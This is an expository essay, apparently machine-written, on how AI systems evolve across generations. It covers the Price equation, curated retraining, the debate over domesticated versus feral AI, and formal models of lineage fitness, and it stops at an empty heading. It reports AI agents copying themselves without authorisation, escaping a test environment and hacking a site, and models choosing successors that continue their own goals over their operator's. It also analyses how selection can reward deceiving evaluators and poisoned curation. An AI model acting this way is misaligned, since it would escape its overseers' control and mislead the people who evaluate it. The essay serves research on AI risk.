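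Von Neumann's argument rests on the self-copying design that Hintze borrowed. If the machine's description of itself includes an extra device that plays no part in reproduction, its offspring can inherit a change to that device and still reproduce. The design proves that a machine can build another as complex as itself, but not that the changes will be improvements. Von Neumann also never defined complication precisely enough for anyone to measure the threshold.

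Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to AI. They start from the logician Stephen Kleene's theorem that for any computable way f of transforming programs, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. This proves that a program can simulate itself for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and output a modified version. They also conjecture that self-improvement can continue without outside help only in systems that can model their own workings in this way. They consider today's language models below that threshold because the models lack complete access to their own weights and mechanisms.

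Models revising their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds and often get worse without outside feedback. This is offered as evidence that improvement requires self-modelling, but the lack of an evaluator would explain it equally well. Self-modelling can't be necessary for improvement in general, because programs in Avida evolved the logic function EQU through selection without any model of themselves. At most, the conjecture applies to systems that direct their own changes without outside selection.

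Zenil and colleagues put the evaluator at the centre of the problem. Let Q be the distribution of text that the parent produces and Q′ the successor's. Standard training minimises the successor's average loss on the parent's text, which equals

H(Q) + D(Q‖Q′)

Here H(Q) is the unpredictability of the parent's text, which the successor can't change, and D is the mismatch between the two distributions. D is never negative and is zero only when Q′ = Q, so the best result is an exact copy. In the breeder's equation, copying exactly corresponds to a heritability of 1 and a selection differential of 0, so there is no response. Limited data and imperfect training will move a real successor away from its parent, but not in any particular direction. The proof covers only pure imitation, and Zenil and colleagues accept that filters, experiments and other goals can give the changes a direction.

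Sometimes the direction can come from the parent's own outputs. Suppose a parent answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives many different wrong answers the rest of the time. A perfect imitator would also be right 40% of the time, but a successor trained on the parent's most common answer would nearly always be right. If the most common answer is wrong, though, the same method makes the mistake permanent.

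A stronger method works because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, factoring a large number can take a huge amount of computation, but multiplying the factors to check them takes very little. A parent that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. If a checker can pick out the correct solutions, the successor can be trained on answers its parent rarely found.

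An imperfect checker can be good enough, depending on the kind of mistake it makes. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and each successor exactly imitates the accepted answers. If the checker accepts wrong answers at random, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 20, and accuracy goes from 1% to 17%, then 80%, then 99%. If it always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers, accuracy reaches 17% and stays there, because the successor now gives only answers that pass.

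Chess programs, theorem provers and systems that optimise code can learn from data they generate themselves because, as Zenil and colleagues point out, the rules of the game, the proof checker and the measured running time stay outside the model's control. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs. But nobody has proved that checking is easier than generating in general, and checking a research plan, for example, may be nearly as hard as writing one. Zenil and colleagues see evaluation as the main difficulty for open-ended improvement, since the evaluator would eventually have to improve as well.

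Checking also can't replace observation. Computation on existing data can't increase the information they contain about the outside world, a theorem called the data-processing inequality. A lineage can get much better at using the data it has, but it will need results from a trial to learn how an untested drug affects patients.

### Comparing three generations

A developer who wants to know what a lineage keeps should test at least a parent, its successor and a grandchild.

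1. Before training starts, set aside questions that neither the training data nor the evaluator will use. Include abilities that nobody is selecting for.
2. Score rare cases separately from common ones. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% reliably takes about 300 questions, so a handful of obscure facts isn't enough.
3. Measure traits that nobody is targeting, such as preferences, refusals and how the model describes itself. Use several different opening instructions, since an inherited trait may show up under only one of them.
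4. Train control successors in the same way from a parent without the selected advantage or trait, and repeat each training run.
5. Give all generations the same tests, and compare each one with its controls.

The scores below are invented to show some patterns to look for.

| Measurement | Parent | Successor | Grandchild | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted ability | 70 | 64 | 64 | A one-time cost of changing the training method |
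| Untargeted ability | 70 | 64 | 58 | A loss that repeats every generation |
| Common facts / rare facts | 90 / 60 | 90 / 45 | 89 / 30 | Loss of rare cases that an average would partly hide |
| Unintended preference (controls stay at 10) | 20 | 30 | 45 | A bias that grows as it passes down |
| Target skill, on new questions | 50 | 58 | 65 | Gains that the next generation inherits and extends |

Three generations can still be too few to reveal a decline. In the chains that Guo and colleagues followed, grammatical consistency was still rising at generation 3 but had fallen below its starting point by generation 10. If full-sized training runs are too expensive to repeat that many times, a longer chain of small models trained by the same method could give some warning of a later decline.

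## Measuring selection and finding out who does the selecting

Comparing parents with their successors shows how much training loses. A population can improve despite those losses if the better systems leave enough extra successors. In 1970, the population geneticist George Price published an equation that measures the gain from selection and the loss from reproduction on the same scale.

### The Price equation

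Suppose a population contains several variants. Variant i makes up a share p_i of the population, scores z_i on some trait, and leaves w_i successors per member. The average score is z̄ and the average number of successors is w̄. The successors of variant i score z_i + d_i on average, so d_i is negative if training weakens the trait.

Variant i supplies a share p_i w_i / w̄ of the next generation, whose average score is therefore

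z̄′ = Σ p_i w_i (z_i + d_i) / w̄

Subtracting the old average and grouping the terms gives

z̄′ − z̄ = (Σ p_i w_i z_i − w̄ z̄) / w̄ + Σ p_i w_i d_i / w̄

The bracket contains the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. So

change in the average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + Σ p_i w_i d_i / w̄

The first term is the effect of selection, and it is positive when variants with higher scores leave more successors. The second is the effect of transmission, which is the average change in score from parent to successor, counting each parent once per successor.

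Suppose three equally common variants score 1, 2 and 3 and leave 1, 2 and 3 successors, respectively. The variants' average score is 2. Of every six successors, one has a parent that scored 1, two have a parent that scored 2, and three have a parent that scored 3. If successors matched their parents, their average score would be (1 + 4 + 9)/6, or 2.33, so selection adds 0.33.

Now suppose that every successor loses 20% of its parent's score in retraining. The new average is 0.8 × 2.33, or 1.87. The loss in transmission is 0.47, which leaves the average below its original value of 2 even though the best variant left three times as many successors as the worst. The average would stay at 2 if each successor lost 1 − 2/2.33, or about 14%, of its parent's score.

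The selection term is the same quantity as S in the breeder's equation. In the earlier example, the models averaged 60 points, the chosen parents 70 and the successors 64, so selection contributed +10 and transmission −6. The breeder's equation assumes that successors keep a fixed share of any parent's advantage. Price's equation doesn't need this assumption because it only splits the total change into two terms. It is true of every population, so it can't predict the next round until someone measures both terms again.

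It also works for a lineage kept as a single system, if we count the rejected candidates. If a laboratory builds five candidates and continues from the best one, that candidate has a fitness of 1 and the other four have 0. The selection term is then the best candidate's score minus the average score of all five.

If the trait is fitness itself and reproduction loses nothing, the equation becomes

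change in average fitness = Var(w) / w̄

This is a simple form of what the statistician Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. His version counts only the heritable part of the variance and leaves out changes in the environment. In the example, the variance is 2/3 and the average is 2, which again gives a gain of 0.33.

The theorem also explains why the gains shrink. With the same three variants and no losses, the next two rounds add 0.24 and 0.15, because the best variant is taking over and the population is becoming more uniform. The average approaches 3 and can't pass it. The loss that would cancel a round's gain shrinks too, from 14% in the first round to 9% in the second. With a 12% loss per round, the average would rise to 2.05 and then fall to 1.99, so a developer who measured only the first round would conclude that the method works.

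A positive selection term doesn't establish that the trait caused the success. If one company's models happen to be polite and cheap, and people copy them because they are cheap, politeness will spread too. Finding out whether politeness helps would require comparing models that have the same price but differ in politeness.

### Choosing the outputs on which a model trains

Selection can also act on the outputs of a single model. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures, often four, for each request, and the user keeps a favourite. Developers train later models on datasets that include some of these favourites. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when this cycle repeats in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

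They assume that a user attaches a reward r(x) to each picture x and picks it from K options with a probability proportional to e^r(x). If K is very large and training reproduces the chosen pictures perfectly, the next model generates x with probability

p′(x) = p(x) e^r(x) / E[e^r]

This has the same form as reproduction, where a variant's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. A picture's fitness here is e^r. Because training is perfect, the transmission term is zero and Fisher's theorem applies, so the average of e^r rises by its variance divided by its average.

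With fewer options, selection is weaker. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^r*

where r* is the highest reward that the original model's pictures can earn. With one option there is no choice, and the guaranteed gain is zero. Suppose that a model draws three kinds of picture equally often, and that their values of e^r are 1, 2 and 3. One round of retraining raises the average from 2 to 2.17 if users choose between two pictures, to 2.26 if they choose among four, and to 2.33 if they choose among very many. Four options are therefore enough for most of the possible gain.

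The cycle ends when the model produces only the pictures with the highest reward. Ferbach and colleagues show that these are the best pictures the original model could already draw, in their original proportions. In this idealised case, selection makes good pictures common but never produces a new kind of picture. Mixing original data into every round preserves variety but lowers the average reward the model can reach. If half of each training set came from the original equal mixture of the three kinds, the average reward would settle at about 2.28 instead of 3, and the model would keep producing all three kinds.

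The cycle will also amplify any preference that determines the choices, whoever holds it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments on small photographs. The reward favoured aeroplanes, and the model drew more and more of them. Hostile curators could push the model in other directions, and adding a limited amount of real data didn't stop them.

### Why stricter selection runs out

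A developer who wants larger gains might test more variants and keep only the best. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 variants will on average be 1.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread) above the mean. The best of 100 will be 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in the number of variants adds less than the one before. Reaching 5 standard deviations, double the lead of the best of 100, would take about two million variants.

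Spreading the same effort over several rounds works much better, as long as new variation appears in each. Suppose a developer can test 100 models. Testing them all at once gives a lead of 2.5 standard deviations. Testing ten, building ten more from the winner, and continuing for ten rounds would give a lead of about 15, if successors inherit each winner's full advantage and every batch varies as widely as the first. If successors inherit only 40% of each winner's advantage over its own batch, the tenth winner still has a lead of about 7. The single large round is better only if they inherit less than about 7% of that advantage.

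The assumption about new variation is the most likely to fail. As a system improves, a larger share of possible changes will make it worse, and a batch of successors may contain nothing better than the parent. Stricter selection can't add anything the earlier models lacked, so new variation has to come from copying errors, new data or deliberate redesign.

### Hendrycks's argument and the comparison with domestication

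The Price equation is the same whether a developer, a market or competition for computing power determines how many successors a variant leaves, but the traits that spread may be very different. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems would evolve by natural selection, which would make them selfish and favour them over people. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can undergo natural selection but reject his argument that it will make them selfish.

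Hendrycks first argues that competition among AI developers meets Lewontin's conditions. There are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of those that do well. He then points out that natural selection usually produces selfish organisms. Altruism evolves mainly toward relatives and toward partners who can return a favour, and he doubts that either condition would hold for AI systems far more capable than people. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and expects those agents to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

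Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions leave open who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all the conditions, since dogs vary in temperament, pass it on, and leave different numbers of puppies. But breeders do the selecting, and they have made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from mating. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. Today's AI systems are domesticated by this standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild.

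Hendrycks treated the difference between natural and artificial selection as unimportant in theory. It doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but his conclusion about selfishness depends on nobody controlling reproduction. This seems to be the strongest point in Boudry and Friederich's reply. It doesn't show that AI will be safe, and they don't claim that it does. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could select them for killing, much as people have bred dogs to fight.

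Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's framework for grading how Darwinian a process is. AI development scores low because engineers borrow improvements from other lineages and sometimes replace whole designs, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps from parent to offspring. But borrowing doesn't necessarily make evolution slower or safer. For example, bacteria that take up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria adapt faster than they would through mutation alone.

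Hendrycks also claims that competition will wear down safety. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer as companies competed. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of its security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. But a plane crash is obvious and passengers can choose another airline, whereas an AI system's mistakes may go unnoticed or harm people who never bought it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences: AI has too many uses for regulators to list every way it might fail, and engineers don't fully understand how it works.

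An AI system that trains its successors might choose which of them to keep, which would be neither domestication nor blind selection. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to think that this would be any blinder than human breeding, since a capable system could plan ahead. But its planning would serve its own aims. In Hao and Ho's hypothetical scenarios, models trained to identify with a goal chose a successor that continued themselves about as often as one that followed the operator. If models made such choices in practice, selection could move away from what people want without any struggle for survival.

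### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

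According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the researchers' central claim is that selfish behaviour is the default when multiplication, heredity, variation and selection come together in an ecosystem. The claim is limited to ecosystems and doesn't cover breeding.

The evidence includes Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and nobody set them a goal. Parasites evolved that saved resources by leaving out the copying steps and using their neighbours' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, and cheats invaded groups that cooperated. Tierra is good evidence that selfish behaviour can evolve in software without anyone designing it, but it is weaker evidence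 about commercial AI because nobody was removing the parasites in Tierra.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give three reasons why human control might not last. The first is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and greater ability may help a system deceive people or evade control, whereas breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping.

They also argue that imperfect control selects for escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that control of AI reproduction must therefore be complete. If each round of a clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a rare resistant variant, and the survivors then multiply equally fast, the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies rises tenfold each round. A variant that starts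 as one copy in 1,000 makes up half the population after three rounds and 91% after four. This applies only if the copies are already reproducing and resistance is heritable.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody centrally controls its reproduction. Users, hobbyists and criminals can all copy and modify the model. Even if the developer selected for obedience, a platform may select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and an attacker may select for usefulness in attacks.

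In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which he later condensed into a PNAS commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry disputes that current methods are close to the ecosystem scenario. The three people he was answering had offered the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of a system moving toward it, but people chose the coding tests that largely determine which of its agents reproduce. He also argues that greater cognitive ability need not make a system harder to control, since programmers have been making chess programs stronger for decades without this happening. The example is weaker than it looks, because skill at chess doesn't help a program get around its operator, whereas skill at programming might.

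Boudry replies that people are still breeding open models, even if there are many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners domesticated crops and dogs without a central plan, and their different tastes made the breeds diverge. If a criminal selects an AI system for fraud, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, not from blind evolution.

That answer doesn't work for traits that nobody wants. Boudry and Friederich say in their own paper that when people copy rituals, songs and beliefs without much thought, selection is relatively blind and can favour ideas that harm the people who hold them. People may copy prompts and add-ons for AI models just as carelessly, so a trait can spread through human decisions without anyone having chosen it.

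In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses would escape a test of 10,000 uses about nine times in ten, but in a product with a million uses a day it would happen about ten times daily.

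Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution didn't produce this behaviour, but argue that it could make the ecosystem scenario possible. The experiments weaken any argument that relies on AI being unable to copy itself, but self-copying alone doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions.

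The rest of the reply is about how much caution the uncertainty justifies. Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They also defend their earlier warning of a "Wuhan moment". Boudry had objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, and that AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues say they meant that the routes by which animal diseases reach people were known before 2020 and that stricter regulation could have narrowed them.

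Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, doubts that all the routes were known, and points out that caution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. On testing, he says that breeders always selected by behaviour and appearance, and knew nothing about genes until recently. That is true, but his paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous during breeding, so breeders can evidently create something dangerous while still controlling its reproduction.

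The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think it could help AI systems reproduce by giving them influence over people. Boudry regards the deception seen so far as imitation of human writing, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. The Price equation suggests a way to test this, which is to measure whether deception is correlated with the number of successors. Contrary to Boudry's reasoning, the two would be correlated if models that mislead users got better ratings and developers built successors from the models with the best ratings.

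A reader responding to Boudry argued that the line between domesticated and feral had collapsed, citing the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. The incident is serious evidence that agents can act outside their developer's control. It would be evidence that they had gone feral only if they had also left copies that made further copies, and if inherited differences affected which copies survived.

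Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), an outside commentary, accepts that AI already meets the basic conditions for evolution, but not that current trends amount to a major transition comparable to the origin of multicellular life. Its reason is that similar changes also happen in ordinary evolution.

### What each side concedes

Boudry and his critics disagree less than the titles of the papers suggest. They agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. He also thinks it plausible that some system will eventually go feral, either by accident or because somebody wants it to. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones.

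| Position | What its defenders concede | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks: competition selects for selfish AI | Competition has made some older technologies safer | Models with weaker restraints keep gaining successors even where customers and regulators try to reward safety |
| Boudry and Friederich: selection of AI resembles domestication | Many generations of autonomous reproduction would probably produce selfish AI | Developers regularly detect models that resist control, and those models leave fewer successors |
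| Müller and colleagues: AI is approaching the ecosystem scenario | Breeding is less likely to end in catastrophe, and today's open-ended systems mostly run in closed test environments | Copies outside human control make further copies, and variants that evade removal become more common |

The evidence in these papers favours domestication as a description of how companies currently produce their main models, because people still decide which models to train, release and withdraw. The description is less certain for open models and for agents that can obtain their own computing power, because no one person could halt all the copying.

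Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and pass on;
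- what produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification;
- what exerts selection, including tests, engagement, sales and evasion of control;
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memory, tools and model merges. They would bar agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves unsupervised. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would have to test the shutdown procedure under unfamiliar conditions.

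These are sensible requirements, but most are prohibitions, not numerical thresholds. One useful measure could be the average number of working copies each system makes without human approval. If it stays below 1, an escaped lineage eventually dies out, but a value close to 1 is still dangerous because the lineage makes more copies first, and each is another chance for a change that raises the average above 1. At an average of 0.5, one escaped system leads to two systems in total, counting itself, while at 0.9 it leads to ten.

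### Questions to ask about a particular case

The first question is who can stop reproduction. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can usually shut down every copy. Once it has published the weights, it can't recall them, though each new copy may still need a person to download and run it. An agent that can rent computers and install itself on them can reproduce without the company or a user. In all these cases, a drill in which staff try to find and stop every copy would be much better evidence of control than a written policy, which is weak evidence.

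The next step is to trace what decides which variants continue. The official criterion may be a safety test or a benchmark, while the actual decisions follow sales, running costs or user ratings. Lineage records make it possible to check this, because they show which variants left successors and how they differed from those that didn't. If an AI system made the choice, the records should also include the criterion it used and who set it.

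The hardest thing to find out is whether the environment rewards variants for spreading, apart from how useful they are. This requires comparing variants that are equally useful. Suppose that two coding agents solve the same share of tasks, but one leaves a file in every project with instructions for other AI tools to call on it. If both start with half of all installations and the agent that leaves the file gets 60% of the new ones, it is spreading faster even though its users get no better code and possibly none of them wanted the file.

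## Working out whether gains are kept and how fast they build up

The Price equation covers one round of selection at a time, but two mathematical models from 2026 follow AI lineages over many generations. Harris proves that, under certain conditions, selection eventually leads to the best designs a lineage can reach. Lo and Zhao calculate how quickly a population approaches a best behaviour that their model fixes in advance.

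### A tree of designs

In biology, most mutations are small, and later ones can reverse them. An AI system that designs its successor might change almost everything at once, and later systems are very unlikely to return to an old design by accident, because the number of programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with one-way movement through an infinite tree of possible programs. Even an exact copy counts as a new point on the tree, one generation further along.

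When program m produces a successor, Q_nm is the probability that the successor is program n. The fitness of program m, f_m, is how much computation people give to its successors for each unit the program had. If program m has an amount of computation y_m, then in the next generation program n has

y′_n = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m

People control f but not Q, because they can decide which successors to run but not what a program will propose. Summing over n shows that total computation is multiplied by the average fitness each generation.

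A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its lineage will do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage has twice as much computation as B's. After three generations, B's lineage is ahead, with about 3.4 units of computation to A's 3.

Harris measures long-run success with the lineage exponent. Let Z_n(s) be the computation that a lineage has after s generations if it starts with one unit at program n. The lineage exponent is then

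g_n = the limit of Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s grows

which is the lineage's average growth factor per generation. It is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. The average is a geometric one because growth multiplies, so a lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 4 and 1 has an exponent of 2, not 2.5. If one lineage has a higher exponent than the rest of the population, its share approaches 100%.

A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. But a bad step can permanently lower the descendant's exponent. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and every program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. The original program has an exponent of 2, but a lineage that starts with a step down can never get above 1, and its share of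 the population eventually vanishes.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine searches for better coding agents and rates each one by the performance of all its descendants, because an agent's own benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement.

### Why fitness can fall for ever

The simplest tree is a single chain, in which every program has exactly one possible successor. Harris points out that the fitnesses along it can be any numbers, including a sequence that falls toward zero, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. The newest program always makes up the whole population, so there are no competing programs to select from.

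A laboratory could follow such a chain if it replaced each system with its successor without comparing the two. Comparing them would prevent the decline. In *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*, Chaitin (2010) also followed a single program, but he modelled its evolution as hill-climbing, so its fitness only rose. However, a rule that accepts only improvements would also reject the kind of harmful mutation on which EQU sometimes depended in Avida.

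### A chance of keeping a gain, and a copy that keeps it

Harris considers two conditions for stopping the decline. The weaker one, η-preservation, requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of producing a successor that is as fit as itself or fitter. A program could meet this condition by sometimes proposing itself as its successor.

This gives only a weak guarantee about long-run fitness. Let f* be the highest fitness the lineage can reach or get arbitrarily close to. Take a program with fitness f and follow only the successors at least as fit as their parents. Their computation grows by a factor of at least ηf per generation, so the long-run geometric mean of the population's fitness is at least ηf*. If η is 10% and f* is 2, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.2.

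Mean fitness can also keep fluctuating. Harris describes a main chain of programs, each with a fitness of 1, in which a share η of each program's successors are the next program in the chain. The other successors start side lineages, whose fitness is zero in one generation and b in the next. When a program in a side lineage has fitness b, a share η of its successors keep that fitness and the rest drop to zero. When η and b are both one half, mean fitness ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.625, even though every generation includes a program with a fitness of 1.

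The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the program and only ever produces more copies of itself. A program with a fitness of 2 that passes on its fitness to only 10% of its successors loses nine tenths of its growth in every generation. With a locked copy, that loss occurs only once, and the copy's line then doubles every generation.

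### Why locking works

Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and η-locking holds, the population's mean fitness converges to f*. To illustrate the main steps, suppose that f* is 2, η is 10%, and we want to show that nearly all the computation ends up with programs whose fitness is above 1.9.

We can divide the population into locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 and everything else. Since the lineage's fitness can get as close to 2 as we like, it eventually reaches a program with a fitness of, say, 1.95. That program leaves a locked copy, whose line then grows by a factor of 1.95 every generation.

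The computation in the rest of the population can't grow that fast. Programs there with a fitness of 1.9 or less contribute a factor of at most 1.9. An unlocked program with a higher fitness could have a factor of up to 2, but at least a tenth of its successors are locked copies that join the other group, so its factor within the rest of the population is at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

The ratio of fit locked copies to everything else therefore grows by at least 2.6% per generation (a factor of 1.95/1.9), and their share approaches 100%. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so the mean fitness converges to 2.

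Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence analysis of canonical genetic algorithms*, proved a related result. A standard form of evolutionary search never settles on the best solution, but it does if it always keeps the best solution found so far. Mutation can eventually reach every solution in his setting, whereas many designs in Harris's tree may be out of reach from the starting program, so f* may be far below what some other lineage could achieve.

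The theorem also doesn't limit how long improvement can take. The first program with a fitness of 1.95 might take a million generations to appear, and doubling its lead at 2.6% per generation would take another 27 generations. Locked copies, which never improve, end up with almost all of the computation. Further progress has to come from a shrinking unlocked minority, so a developer who wanted progress to continue would have to reserve some computation for new designs.

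### What happens without an upper limit

If fitness has no upper limit, locking still ensures that the population's mean fitness reaches arbitrarily high values from time to time. But unfit programs no longer have to disappear. Suppose each new program is so much fitter than the last that its successors vastly outnumber all earlier locked copies. If 10% of those successors are locked copies, 10% continue the improvement, and 80% are useless, then nearly 80% of the population will be useless in every generation. Harris doesn't know whether mean fitness must eventually stay high or can keep falling back.

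Under either of Harris's conditions, unbounded fitness also makes the total computation in his model grow faster than exponentially. This growth is not evidence of runaway improvement, because fitness here is computation granted by people, and the growth comes from assuming that they can always grant a bigger multiple. A chatbot could gain fitness every year by becoming more popular without becoming any more capable. Conversely, if a laboratory limits how much computation any one system's successors can receive, fitness is bounded even if capability keeps rising.

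### Usefulness and deception

High fitness benefits people only if it goes with usefulness. Harris allows programs with the same fitness to differ in usefulness. If the average usefulness of programs with equal fitness changes smoothly with fitness and stays within fixed limits, then under locking with bounded fitness, the population's expected usefulness converges to the average at f*.

The result fails if harm has no limit. Suppose almost every program brings a benefit of 1, but one in a million causes a loss of 10 million. The average benefit is then about −9, even though fitness could be close to its maximum throughout.

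Boudry and his critics disagreed about whether deception helps an AI system spread. Harris works out what follows if it does. He assumes that fitness is the sum of contributions from capability and from deceiving human evaluators, that any level of one can occur with any level of the other, and that successors inherit the two independently. With locking and bounded fitness, selection then maximises both. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, the highest possible fitness is 12. When the population's average fitness reaches 11.9, deception must contribute at least 1.9 on average, because capability can't contribute more than 10.

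The same argument favours honesty if evaluators usually catch and penalise deception, since the honest strategy then makes the larger contribution. The theorem therefore shows that even a small, dependable reward for deception is enough to make AI systems deceptive, however large the reward for capability, but it doesn't predict that they will become deceptive.

Harris suggests allocating computation by performance on automatically scored tasks instead of by human judgment. This would remove selection for deceiving human evaluators, though a lineage could still learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. The suggestion seems hardest to follow for abilities such as research judgment, which have no good automatic score.

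He calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people or other programs do. They also can't merge or reuse parts of one another's code, though developers of open models do this all the time. Another weak point is the assumption that a locked copy keeps its fitness for ever. In practice, users' needs change, and an unaltered system may receive less computation than it used to.

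### Measuring how far behaviour is from the best

Harris's theorems concern where a population ends up. Lo and Zhao also work out how long it takes to get there, using a much narrower model in which every individual chooses between two actions. In each generation, the environment makes one action succeed for everybody, action a with probability p and action b otherwise. Individuals that chose the successful action leave m successors each, and the others leave none.

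If a share f of a lineage chooses a, the lineage grows by a factor of mf when a succeeds and m(1 − f) when b does. Its expected logarithmic growth is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is highest when f = p. Always choosing the likelier action would be a mistake, because the whole lineage would die out the first time the other action succeeded. Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently from this optimum:

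R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's. With natural logarithms, a success probability of 0.8 and a behaviour of 0.5, it is

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.193

A lineage with the best behaviour grows about 21% faster per generation over the long run, since e^0.193 is 1.21. Near the optimum, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from it, so halving that distance cuts regret to about a quarter.

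### Waiting for the best variant or learning

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 except one individual in a million, which already behaves perfectly. If behaviour never changes, the population can improve only as the perfect lineage spreads. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the perfect lineage to the rest rises by an average of 0.193 per generation. It must rise by 13.8, the logarithm of a million, for the two to be equal, which takes about 72 generations (13.8/0.193). Chance makes individual cases vary by about 24 generations in either direction. If no individual starts with the perfect behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation.

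Now suppose individuals learn and pass on what they learn. Each generation moves a fraction λ of the remaining distance toward the best behaviour. λ combines how much they learn with how faithfully their successors inherit it. If λ is one half, behaviour goes from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.725 and so on. Regret falls from 0.193 to 0.054, 0.015, 0.0040, 0.0011 and 0.0003, so it drops below 0.001 in five generations without a rare variant having to spread.

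In agent-directed evolution, a search comes before the learning step. Each of n variants closes a random fraction of the remaining distance, up to a maximum of ρ, and the variant that the evaluator picks then learns as before. In the long run, Lo and Zhao show, regret shrinks exponentially at these rates per generation:

- 2Δ with selection alone, where Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour;
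- −2 ln(1 − λ) with inherited learning;
- −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G with search as well, where G is the average gain from picking the best of n variants.

In the ranking theorem, the effectiveness of learning, λ, must be greater than 1 − e^(−Δ) for agent-directed evolution to be fastest and selection alone slowest. This threshold is 0.175 in the example. The ranking holds for the long-run rates and for the expected time to reach a sufficiently strict target.

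Learning that is too weak to meet this condition can make the last stage of adaptation slower than it would be under selection alone, because the learners gradually catch up with the perfect lineage, which then loses the growth advantage that would have let it replace them. If λ were 0.1 in the example, regret would eventually shrink at a rate of 0.21 per generation, compared with 0.39 if nobody learned.

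### What extra search adds

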